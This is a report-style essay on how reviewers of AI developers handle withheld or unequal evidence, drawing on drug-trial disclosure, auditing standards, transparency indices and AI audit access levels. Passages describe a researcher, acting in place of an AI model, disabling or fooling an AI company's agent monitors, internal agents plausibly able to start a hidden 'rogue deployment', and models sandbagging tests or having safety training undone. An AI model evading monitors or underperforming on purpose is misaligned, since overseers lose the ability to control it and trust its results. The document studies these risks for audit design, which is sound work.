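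| | Remission on reboxetine | Remission on placebo | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published trial | 60 of 126 (48%) | 34 of 128 (27%) | 2.51 |
| All seven trials | 455 of 1,064 (43%) | 413 of 1,058 (39%) | 1.17 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of remission on the drug with the odds on placebo, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Reboxetine looked impressive in the published trial, but across all seven trials the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Reboxetine also did worse than the most commonly prescribed class of antidepressants, and side effects led more patients to stop taking it than to stop taking placebo.

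IQWiG found proof of harm from reboxetine and no proof of benefit in its final report, summarised in *Antidepressants* (2009). It noted two narrow exceptions, which were signs of a benefit in one trial of 52 hospital patients and in another on preventing relapse. The Federal Joint Committee excluded reboxetine from reimbursement in September 2010, although IQWiG (2010) reported a month later that the decision had not yet taken legal effect.

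The dispute over reboxetine continued even after the full data were available. The European Medicines Agency later judged that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, according to Pink Sheet's *EU Regulators Contradict Germany's Assessment Of Pfizer Anti-Depressant*.

Reviewers should not presume from the reboxetine case that a company withholding data is hiding bad news. Mirtazapine is a counterexample. In June 2009 IQWiG attached a caveat to its mirtazapine results because the missing data might have seriously biased them. Essex Pharma then disclosed its data too. With full information on 27 trials, IQWiG dropped the caveat and found proof that more patients improved on mirtazapine than on placebo, though more also stopped treatment because of side effects.

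If IQWiG had presumed in June that all the missing data were unfavourable, it would have been about right on reboxetine but wrong on mirtazapine. If it had ignored the refusals and analysed only the public data, it would have reached the right conclusion on mirtazapine but reported a benefit for reboxetine that the full data did not support. Its actual wording was accurate for both drugs. Two drugs are too few to show how often withheld data are unfavourable, and a reviewer facing a refusal doesn't know that rate either.

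IQWiG's approach applies fairly well to AI developers, because a developer that advertises its safety testing is making a claim, much like a manufacturer that advertises a drug. But IQWiG's refusal of all confidential material does not carry over, because nobody should publish the details of a biological risk assessment, and a reviewer who followed that rule would never see them.

### Do auditing standards support adverse inferences?

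Brundage and colleagues recommend a harsher approach for AI audits. They write that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors "should make adverse inferences consistent with established practice in other ...". They cite as examples ISA 705 and its counterpart AS 3105, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies.

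Neither ISA 705 nor AS 3105 supports an adverse inference in the sense of presuming that the hidden fact is unfavourable. Under both standards, missing evidence leads to a qualification or a disclaimer, and only evidence of errors can lead to an adverse opinion. AS 3105 is somewhat stricter about restrictions that the company itself imposes, since the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if they are significant.

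With the test log missing, an auditor who followed the standards would write that she could not determine whether the company tested every candidate, whereas one who drew an adverse inference would write that the company did not test every candidate.

The recommendation could also mean, more loosely, that an unjustified refusal should have unpleasant consequences for the company. The standards support this looser claim. Investors dislike disclaimers, and under ISA 705 a refusal can raise the auditor's assessment of fraud risk or lead her to drop the client. A refusal is therefore relevant to how far she should trust management, but it doesn't establish what the document contains.

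Brundage and colleagues also attach conditions that the standards lack. They would penalise only unjustified refusals, and they want a fair process for arbitrating disputes. Under ISA 705, even a company with a good reason for withholding evidence can receive a disclaimer. Their proposal is closer to the American rule on uncooperative exporters than to either auditing standard. It may still be a good proposal, but its supporters have to defend it on its merits rather than by citing accountants' practice.

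### When the secrecy may be legitimate

The best reason for adverse inferences is that without them a company can benefit from refusing to hand over a document. Suppose a company's log shows that staff skipped twelve tests. If the company hands over the log, the reviewer reports twelve skipped tests. If it refuses, she reports that she could not tell whether any were skipped, which is better for the company. An adverse inference removes that advantage, and an innocent company can avoid it by handing over the log.

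That last step fails if the company is innocent but not free to show the log. A developer whose log contains instructions for growing a dangerous virus would have to either disclose them or accept a false finding that it skipped its tests. A rule that pressures companies to share such material could do more harm than the missed tests. It would also let a hostile reviewer produce findings against a company just by asking for documents she knew it could not release.

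Adverse inferences are also vague. The withheld log might show one missed test on a minor model or no tests at all since March, and a reviewer cannot tell which from the refusal. If she writes "the company skipped tests", her readers have to guess how many. If the same report describes a missed test that she found in the records, readers may also struggle to tell what she found from what she presumed.

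Treating the claim as unproven avoids most of these problems, because it does not depend on the company's motive. Even if the company is withholding documents to protect the public from a virus, it still has not shown that it tested every candidate. The reviewer can say so without accusing anyone, and can add that the reason for the refusal seemed sound. This is a little hard on a company that did all its tests and cannot prove it. But the company made the claim, and readers should not have to take it on trust just because the evidence is dangerous.

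The weakness of this approach is that it treats a stubborn company and a careful one alike. The reviewer can correct for that by reporting the safeguards she offered and the reasons the company gave for rejecting them. If the refusal broke a contract, she can also report the breach as a finding, without presuming anything about what the log contains.

If the two sides dispute the company's reason for withholding pages, an arbitrator they both trust could read those pages and report only whether the reason holds. If a company gives no good reason and also rejects an arbitrator, few innocent explanations are left.

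Even when a company refuses access without giving a reason, the reviewer should label any suspicion as such and keep it separate from her findings. She could write: "We offered to read the test log on the company's premises, or to let an arbitrator read it. The company refused both offers and gave no reason. It has not shown that it tested every release candidate. We suspect that the log has gaps, but we have not seen it."

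## How can one report cover parties that disclosed unequal amounts?

Suppose a legislator wants to know how many of five AI developers tested every release candidate last year. A reviewer asks all five for their test logs. Alder, Birch and Cedar share theirs, which show that Alder and Birch tested every candidate and that Cedar skipped four. Dogwood and Elm refuse, and each instead sends a presentation in which it states that it tests every release candidate.

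If the reviewer believes the slides, she will report that four of the five companies complied (80 per cent), but only two (40 per cent) have logs that confirm compliance. The true figure could be 40, 60 or 80 per cent, and she has too little evidence to say which.

### Gaps that are not random

Two of the three developers that opened their files complied, but the reviewer can't infer that about two thirds of all developers do, because companies don't decide at random whether to disclose. A company whose log shows skipped tests has an extra reason to withhold it, so Dogwood and Elm may not resemble the other three.

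Disclosed logs can make testing look more complete than it is. In a hypothetical group of a thousand developers, 600 tested everything and 400 did not. A fifth of the first group and three fifths of the second withhold their logs. The reviewer therefore receives 480 logs from developers that tested everything and 160 from developers that did not, so 75 per cent of the logs she reads show complete testing. The true figure is 60 per cent for all developers and only 33 per cent for those that withheld their logs. A larger sample would not help, because she would still get 75 per cent from ten thousand developers with the same rates of testing and withholding.

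She cannot simply subtract fifteen points either, because she does not know how strongly refusals correlate with bad results. A company may also withhold data that turn out favourable, as in the mirtazapine case.

Rankings make the problem worse. If the reviewer takes the slides at face value, Cedar comes last, below two companies that showed her nothing else, and its managers may send only slides next year. If she ranks the companies by what she could confirm, Dogwood and Elm share last place with Cedar even if they never skipped a test. Both rankings depend on how much each company disclosed, although the legislator asked about testing.

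A mild real example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, grades nine AI companies. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to its own internal use of a model, and it made the unflattering disclosure that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier and gave no other company that advice. OpenAI still shared the top grade for risk assessment, so its candour does not seem to have hurt it much. But someone comparing the recommendations could easily conclude that only OpenAI tests late, even though the other eight companies did not disclose when they test.

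### A table of claims by party

The reviewer can avoid most of these problems by judging each claim separately for each company. She gives every combination one of four marks:

- **Verified:** evidence beyond the company's own account supports the claim.
- **Summary only:** the company makes the claim, and she could not check it.
- **Contradicted:** she has sufficient evidence that the claim is false.
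- **Unknown:** she has neither evidence nor a clear statement from the company.

Suppose the legislator adds two questions, about approvals by the safety committee and reports to the board.

| Claim | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Elm | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested every release candidate | Verified | Verified | Contradicted | Summary only | Summary only | 40–80% |
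| Safety committee approved every release in advance | Verified | Verified | Verified | Summary only | Contradicted | 60–80% |
| Told the board about every serious incident within three days | Verified | Contradicted | Unknown | Unknown | Summary only | 20–80% |

The reviewer counts only the verified cells to get the lower figure in the last column. She adds the cells marked "summary only" or "unknown" to get the higher figure, because any of those companies may have complied.

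Auditors can reach a firm conclusion about a company that sends only slides. Elm, for example, contradicted itself when one slide listed a release on 3 May and another dated the committee's approval to 5 May. A company that opens most of its files can still leave a gap in the evidence, as Cedar did when its lawyers withheld the board papers as legally privileged.

"Summary only" and "unknown" have the same effect on the range, but the reviewer should distinguish between them. Dogwood has said nothing about incidents, but it has stated that it tested every candidate, and anyone who later finds a skipped test can hold it accountable for that claim.

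The reviewer can also use the table to answer questions about whole companies. If the legislator asks which companies kept all three commitments, the reviewer can name Alder. Birch, Cedar and Elm each broke one, and Dogwood is unresolved, so either 20 or 40 per cent of the companies kept all three. That answer is fairly precise even though six of the fifteen cells are unresolved, because one contradicted cell rules a company out however many of its other cells are blank.

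Adding up the marks as points would be a mistake. If each verified claim earned one point, Cedar would score one out of three, and readers could not tell that it lost one point for skipping tests and the other for withholding privileged papers.

A reviewer may also mark a cell "unknown" because she missed information that was public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Six of the companies had not submitted a report, so the researchers searched public sources themselves and had an AI agent search separately. On average, the agent found information on 13 indicators per company that the researchers had missed, and the researchers found information on 8 that the agent had missed. Some of what the agent found only looked relevant, so experts still had to check it. Before a reviewer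 marks a cell "unknown", she should note where she looked and ask the company whether she has missed anything.

### Only the evidence that every party gave

The reviewer should choose a policy for unequal evidence before she knows whom it favours. The simplest policy, using only the kinds of evidence that all the companies supplied, is indefensible in a review of conduct because it can require her to report something she knows is false. In the five-company case, she would set the logs aside and compare presentations. If Cedar's managers also have a slide claiming that they test everything, she would report that all five companies comply, although she has read a log that proves otherwise.

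The policy works much better when the question is about the documents themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, using only the text of each framework. Their organisation, SaferAI, had used all public documents in an earlier assessment. They narrowed the evidence partly because some companies publish far more than others, which could favour larger companies.

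Stelling and colleagues score a framework 0 per cent on any criterion it does not mention, even if the company describes the relevant practice elsewhere. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, or probing a model for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. The researchers explain that this may have been an experiment that Anthropic has since dropped, so it is unclear whether a later framework should get credit for it.

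Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. These scores are for an earlier generation of documents. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed, and SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

A zero accurately describes the text but does not show that the company does nothing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies that do good work but write little about it, and overrate companies that promise a lot but do not follow through. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which committed to sharing test results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, where developers usually report such results.

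The choice of evidence can also change which company scores higher. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. They report that AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Both results may be right, since Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on some points, while broader assessments also consider things like published safety research.

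### Leaving out parties below a minimum

A reviewer could instead leave out any company that disclosed too little. In the example, she would drop Dogwood and Elm and report that two of the remaining three companies, or 67 per cent, complied. That is true of the three companies, but readers will tend to remember it as a figure for the industry.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how much including companies that don't submit reports can change an average. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports and scored the fourteen that did. In 2025 they contacted 23 companies, and only seven agreed. To avoid leaving out some of the most important developers, Wan and colleagues used public material to write reports on six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The average score fell from 58 to about 41 out of 100.

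Part of that fall comes from counting companies that had not taken part. The published figures imply that the seven companies that submitted reports averaged at least 49 points, and the other six at most 31. Under the 2024 rule, the average would have fallen by at most nine points instead of seventeen. The researchers had also changed all but nine of the hundred indicators, so neither comparison is exact.

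Including the six was still the better decision, because a transparency index that left out uncooperative companies would make companies overall look more transparent than they are.

### All the evidence, graded

The remaining policy is to use all the evidence and show how strong it is, as the claims-by-party table does. For the legislator's first question, this gives a range of 40 to 80 per cent and shows which two companies cause the uncertainty. It is the only one of the three answers that uses Cedar's log without assuming anything about Dogwood and Elm, though she may find so wide a range unsatisfying.

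The Future of Life Institute also combines unequal evidence, but it grades the companies. For the 2026 edition, its staff collected public material on all nine companies and sent each a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four that did not. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in up to six areas each. One of the 37 indicators they considered was whether a company answered the survey.

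The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Most survey answers therefore count as "summary only" in this report.

Answers from a 2025 edition show why that label matters. The Future of Life Institute asked whether companies commissioned independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. xAI answered no. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, answered yes, but explained that it intended to share its model with certain organisations and preferred not to name them. No outsider could check that plan, so Zhipu's answer is better than xAI's plain admission only if taken at face value.

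Letter grades tend to hide differences in disclosure, because an F can reflect either missing evidence or evidence of harm. In the 2026 edition, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all received an F for governance and accountability. Some experts had found "not much to evaluate" at these companies, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. xAI received an F for current harms, and the experts cited reports that people had used its chatbot to produce sexual images of minors. The institute publishes averages and keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed about the companies that disclosed little.

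The institute gives its experts context on why some documents are missing. Chinese developers publish few voluntary safety commitments, which the institute suggests may partly reflect what their regulators expect of them. The experts received a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area.

Grading all the evidence and reporting a range is the best of the three policies for a review of conduct. Restricting the evidence suits comparisons of published texts. Leaving parties out is acceptable if the reviewer names them and puts the number next to the result: "Two of the three companies that showed us their logs had tested every candidate. Dogwood and Elm refused to show us theirs."

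### The same company in three assessments

These choices can decide whether a company appears in a ranking at all.

| Company | Safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues | AI Safety Index 2026, Future of Life Institute | Transparency Index 2025, Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | No score; it had published no framework | F, the lowest of nine | Scored from public material; among the lowest three |
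| Z.ai | No score; it had published no framework | D- | No score; it did not reply |
| Cohere | 8%, the lowest of twelve | Not covered | No score; it declined |

Cohere, Mistral and Z.ai all promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Cohere published one and came last in the framework ranking. Mistral and Z.ai were among six companies that did not, and they do not appear in the ranking. Stelling and colleagues name the six in a footnote, but a reader who saw only the table of scores could think that Cohere had done the least to keep its promise.

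Six extra rows labeled "promised a framework, published none" would have prevented this. These six companies should be marked "contradicted" on the narrow claim "the company published a framework".

### Pooled and anonymous findings

Companies may share more if the report does not link the results to them by name. In early 2026 METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, and companies told it privately about incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

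The progress report gives the main conclusions for AI companies as a group. METR concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says it could conclude this without the caveats that earlier projects needed because of the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access.

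Pooled conclusions like these are useful to a legislator worried about the industry. They are much less useful to a customer choosing among the four companies, because the first conclusion could describe some of them better than others.

METR's access was also uneven. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR describes the exercise as unique within the project, so on the claim "a skilled insider could not defeat the monitors", Anthropic would get "contradicted" and the other three companies "unknown". Concluding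 from these ratings that Anthropic had the weakest monitors would penalise it for letting the researcher in.

Anonymity is hard to maintain in a small group. Suppose the reviewer writes, "One of the three companies that opened their logs had skipped four tests." If Alder and Birch publish their logs, everyone will know it was Cedar. If they don't, all three companies that cooperated will be under suspicion, while Dogwood and Elm, which did not open their logs, will not. "At least one of the five companies skipped tests" is fairer, though it reveals less. If the legislator has to act on the results, the reviewer should name the companies, and should tell them it will do so before they open their files.

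Wan and colleagues named the companies that refused to take part but did not say which company gave which reason. One had argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell mainly to other businesses. The argument looks weak because the three highest scorers in the index are all such companies, but readers do not know which company to challenge. The paper also counts ten companies that did not participate but names only nine. A reviewer who publishes a list of refusals should check that it matches the stated total.

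### Redaction notices and drafts

A comparative report should use the same format for every company's redaction notices. Otherwise the company that explains its redactions most fully may look the most secretive. Each notice can state what is missing, who asked for the omission and why, and whether the reviewer read the material. The notice in Cedar's third cell might read: "Cedar withheld its board papers on incidents as legally privileged. We did not read them."

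Wan and colleagues generally gave a company the point for an indicator if a contract prohibited it from disclosing the information and the company clearly said so. This makes sense in an index of openness, because the company has been open about what it cannot share. In a review of conduct, the cell would still be "unknown", because a good reason for withholding evidence does not support the claim.

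Each company should also see a draft of its own column. Wan and colleagues sent initial scores to all thirteen companies, including the six that had submitted nothing, and gave them a week for a first response. On average, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 of the 100 indicators, and scores rose by almost ten points, with AI21 Labs gaining nineteen.

Such gains are harmless in a transparency index, since a company that supplies missing information has become more transparent, but they call for more caution in a review of conduct. Companies have much more reason to correct mistakes that hurt them than mistakes in their favour, so comments on a draft will mostly raise results, and the companies that reply at length will gain most. The reviewer can limit this by grading replies like any other evidence. If Dogwood sends its full test log, she may be able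 to change "summary only" to "verified". If it sends only an objection, she keeps the mark and prints the objection.

No company should be able to veto the contents of its own column in a comparative report. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it made the final decision on which parts of outside testers' findings went into its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. If one company had that power over a comparative report, it could remove its contradicted cells while its competitors' remained.

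### When a party withdraws

Suppose Cedar reads the draft, sees that the reviewer found four skipped tests, and withdraws from the review. The result for the first claim then depends on what the reviewer does with Cedar's column.

| Treatment of Cedar | Share that tested every candidate |
|---|---|
| Keep the finding | 40–80% |
| Keep Cedar in the table, but mark the claim "unknown" | 40–100% |
| Delete Cedar from the report | 50–100% |

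If she deletes Cedar from the report, the industry looks better because a company that broke the rule has left. She should agree with all five companies on how to handle withdrawals before any of them shows her a file. The safest term is that evidence she has already read stays in the report. If a company won't accept that, she can at least insist on keeping its name in the table, with the date it withdrew and a note on whether it had seen the draft.

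The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI did not submit a survey response in 2026, for the first time since the first edition. Five companies took part, the same number as in the previous edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), so the total would not have revealed xAI's absence. The institute still ranked xAI, which dropped from fourth place to seventh. The missing response may have contributed to the drop, but the experts also criticised large gaps in xAI's testing and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

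Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that 74 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral both submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025. The researchers scored them anyway, so readers can see that Anthropic lost only 5 points while Mistral lost 37.

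## Which claims about an AI developer can be checked without model access?

All three claims in the legislator's table were about what people at the companies did, and people who run tests, approve releases or report incidents usually leave records. Developers also make claims about the models themselves. A reviewer who cannot query, test or inspect the model may be unable to confirm these claims, even when the company gives her every document she asks for.

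### Six kinds of claim

A developer might announce a new model like this:

"Our safety committee approved the release on 2 June. We used a biology test that covers every step an amateur would find hard. The model answered 31 per cent of the questions correctly, below our limit of 40 per cent. The model cannot give an amateur meaningful help in making a weapon. Our filters block dangerous requests. The model we tested is the one our customers use."

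The six sentences need different evidence. The table shows how far a reviewer can verify each one in a document-only review, which relies on records and interviews.

| Claim | Kind | Without model access | What model access would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee approved the release | Governance | She can settle it | Nothing |
| The test covers the hard steps | Method | She can settle it | Little |
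| The model scored 31 per cent | Result | She can only find it inconsistent with other records | A rerun of the test |
| The tested model is the one customers use | Identity | She can only find it inconsistent with other records | A comparison of the two models' answers |
| The model cannot help an amateur | Capability | She cannot confirm it, though a stray record may refute it | Tests with the safeguards switched off |
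| The filters block dangerous requests | Safeguards | She cannot confirm it, though a stray record may refute it | Attempts to get past the filters |

Minutes written at the time are about the most direct evidence of an approval that any auditor can get. If the original minutes record a vote on 2 June and three members who were present separately remember it, the reviewer can state that the committee approved the release. An elaborate forgery could still deceive her, but it could deceive any auditor, and access to the model would not protect her.

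A biologist can also check the claim about method by reading the questions and scoring rules, because they are the test. If she reads all two hundred questions, she may notice that none deals with growing the organism, which amateurs find very hard. The test would then miss a hard step, whatever the model scored. But she cannot tell from the test plan whether staff followed it.

Results are harder to check. Rescoring the model's saved answers could prove the announcement wrong, but if the reviewer also gets 31 per cent, she knows only that the records agree, and they could all contain the same mistake from the day of the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, reports that outsiders who rerun a company's tests tend to find errors in how staff carried out the original test, scores that change when a question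 is slightly reworded, and unnoticed biases in the scoring. Settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, can also affect the results.

The claim that the tested model is the one released has the same weakness. A reviewer can spot a contradiction if the test log lists version 14 and the release record lists version 16, but if both list version 14, she still relies on the company to have labelled the models correctly. Even the same model can behave differently for customers than it did in testing, because the company may have changed its standing instructions, filters or tools. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and warn that audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

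Claims about capability and safeguards cover attempts that nobody has made yet, so existing records cannot confirm them. A low test score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it refused to answer, that the testers prompted it poorly, or that it detected the test and deliberately did badly (sandbagging). However, a single record can refute such a claim. For example, an incident report about a customer who got past the filters would show that they do not block every dangerous request.

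The company can narrow this gap somewhat without giving access to the model. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that reading it helps evaluators distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a model's real limits. If the company saved the reasoning from its biology test, the reviewer can read it like any other record. She would then know more about why the model scored 31 per cent, but not how it would have done with better questions.

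Once a model is on sale, the reviewer can open an account and test the filters herself, though her review would then no longer be document-only. This is worth doing, but *Expanding External Access* points out that the safeguards on a public model can hide its true capabilities, and that query limits may prevent statistically meaningful results. To test an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards removed, she needs the company's help.

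### Four tiers of information

Homewood and colleagues sort the information a reviewer might see into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by management, public documents | How the company intends to govern safety |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | How it has turned those intentions into procedures |
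| Operational | Staff interviews, walkthroughs, meetings the reviewer attends, message threads | What staff do in practice |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, monitoring tools, queries to the model, model weights | How the models and the systems around them behave |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its behaviour.)

Their "minimalist" option for a compliance review uses structural information alone. This is cheap, senior staff can handle the requests, and the security risk is low. But a reviewer who sees only charts, board minutes and signed statements can say very little about the announcement. She may be able to confirm that a safety committee exists, who sits on it and whether the board heard about the release. The email in which the committee gave its approval belongs to the procedural tier, so even the claim about governance may be out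 of reach. She could write:

"The company has a safety committee with written authority to stop a release. The board received the committee's report on 9 June. We did not examine how the committee reached its decision."

Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that such a review gives limited assurance that a developer actually complies with its rules. The reviewer is likely to miss gradual departures from them, can't compare the developer's official account with logs or internal messages, and learns nothing about its safety culture. The reviewer's recommendations may also be too generic to improve anything.

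A reviewer can use procedural records to judge whether the company's procedures could work, and operational evidence to find out whether staff follow them. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Boeing 737 MAX. A reviewer who had read only Boeing's documented procedures would have had no reason to object, but audits of operations revealed that staff systematically failed to follow them, which contributed to fatal accidents.

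The technical tier covers both document-only reviews and reviews with model access. It includes test results and system logs, which a company can send to a reviewer, and queries to the model, which require access to it. Gomez and colleagues conclude that restricting technical information eliminates assurance about the model itself and severely weakens assurance about the systems around it. That seems right if the company withholds the whole tier. If it provides the logs and results but not the model, the reviewer can at least look for contradictions in the claims about results and identity.

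Some safety commitments are too vague to verify with any tier of information. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning these into controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In their hypothetical example, a company wants its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) to stay accurate after release. The five controls include naming two employees to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a check-in meeting after each release.

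A reviewer who sees only documents could check all five controls and still not know whether the safety case was accurate, because someone could discover a way around the safeguards the day after the quarterly review. The translation has replaced a claim about safeguards with a claim about governance. This is often sensible, but she should then report that the five controls were in place, not that the safety case remained accurate.

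Homewood and colleagues also distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework and its implementation are good enough to manage the risks. A company can comply fully with a framework whose requirements are too weak.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from limited to very high assurance, and determine what access an audit needs to justify each level of confidence.

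| Level | Access to the models | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off | In three weeks of testing, she found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that only skilled testing brings out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some view of the models' internal workings; all safeguards removable | She reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas she did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
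| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, for years | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, including of the hardware | The company kept to agreed restrictions on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of yet |

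An AAL-1 audit covers one system and usually takes a few weeks to a few months. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that it would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor queries the model through an API, which lets her software send questions and collect the answers. She can read the model's chain of thought and see the scores it gave to possible next words. She runs her own tests for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards.

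The auditor's evidence about the company is much thinner. She receives signed statements, an organisation chart, a list of key staff, and assurances about how the company trained the model. She may also interview key staff and see some confidential material about the system and the decisions around it. She accepts most of what the company tells her without checking it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not count as an audit under some standards in other industries.

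An AAL-2 audit takes months at least and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor still uses the company's documents, but bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She reads samples of the training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and reports of past incidents. She interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams about how they make decisions in practice.

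Several AAL-2 methods address the claims that documents leave open. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests to check the claim about results. To check the claim about capability, she uses data from inside the model to look for sandbagging. To check identity, she develops statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's output that let her compare the model she audited with the one customers use. Such an audit would have given readers good reason to believe most of the announcement, as long as the company was not actively deceiving the auditor.

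Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year and considered the two higher levels not yet feasible.

Brundage and colleagues treat the ability to query the model as the minimum for auditing AI systems at any level, including AAL-1, the lowest. An AAL-1 auditor may rely heavily on the company's statements about its organisation, but she also tests the system herself. A document-only review lacks this testing, which is part of even the lowest level.

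However, she may know more about governance than an AAL-1 auditor does. If the company lets her read its decision records and incident reports and interview staff across several teams, she has much of the organisational evidence that an auditor would otherwise get only at AAL-2. She could then be surer than an AAL-1 auditor that the committee approved the release, while knowing less about the model than that auditor learned in a few hours with the API. Calling the whole review "below AAL-1" would be correct but would hide this difference. She would do better to describe her evidence about the organisation and about the model separately.

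The AAL-1 label also seems to be applied more loosely in practice than the scale defines it. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. Gomez and colleagues describe the evidence Anthropic supplied for that review as written responses, interviews and checklist answers, and mention no testing of the model. A reader who sees "AAL-1" on a report should therefore still check whether the auditor queried a model.

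### Is querying the model enough?

Documents may not settle claims about capability, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries are not enough either. With black-box access, auditors can only send a model questions and read its answers. The paper compares this with white-box access, which lets auditors examine the weights and internal calculations and train the model further. It also introduces "outside-the-box" access to records such as the company's methods, code, training data and internal test results.

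One objection is that a model can receive too many different inputs for anyone to try them all. Suppose a filter fails on one dangerous request in 10,000. An auditor who tries 1,000 random dangerous requests will see no failures about 90 per cent of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). If people send the model 50,000 dangerous requests a month, about five will get through. The real number could be much higher, because attackers don't choose their requests at random.

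Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the auditor's tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor limited to queries can't examine the filters separately from the model behind them, or train the model further to see whether a dangerous skill resurfaces. Some researchers have almost entirely undone a model's safety training by training it further on a small number of harmful examples.

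Looking inside a model can sometimes provide evidence that it lacks a property. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the model can collect conversations in which it didn't do this, but it might in the next one. If she could show that the model's internal calculations contain no information about whether the user is liberal or conservative, she would have a much stronger reason to think that it doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues admit that the tools for this are imperfect.

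Casper and colleagues' case for outside-the-box access matters most for document-only reviews. Their comparison of techniques shows that even an auditor with full white-box access cannot evaluate the company's methods or training data unless she also has the records. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data knows which social biases to look for. Records of internal tests let her concentrate on dangers that the company has not tested for. Casper and colleagues add that a brief summary such as a model card is less informative than comprehensive documentation of training and testing.

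According to Casper and colleagues, development records help auditors design tests, offer clues about possible problems, and help trace problems to their sources. An auditor with no model access can't run the tests she designs and may be unable to follow up the clues, so the records are most useful to someone who can also query the model.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, extended the argument to European regulation of general-purpose AI. They write that current outside evaluations mostly amount to asking a machine whether it is safe. This is a little unfair, since an auditor who tries to break a filter doesn't rely on the model's description of itself. The techniques they list include attempts to break safeguards and tests under unfamiliar conditions, which need only queries, and searches for hidden triggers that need data from inside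 the model.

More recent experiments suggest that queries are better than these papers imply, at least for some purposes. *AuditBench* (2026) trained models to have hidden behaviours and asked an AI agent to find them with various tools. The most successful tools queried the model in structured ways, and they beat white-box tools, which look inside it. The white-box tools did help with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in one group, but it stayed at around 34 per cent in another.

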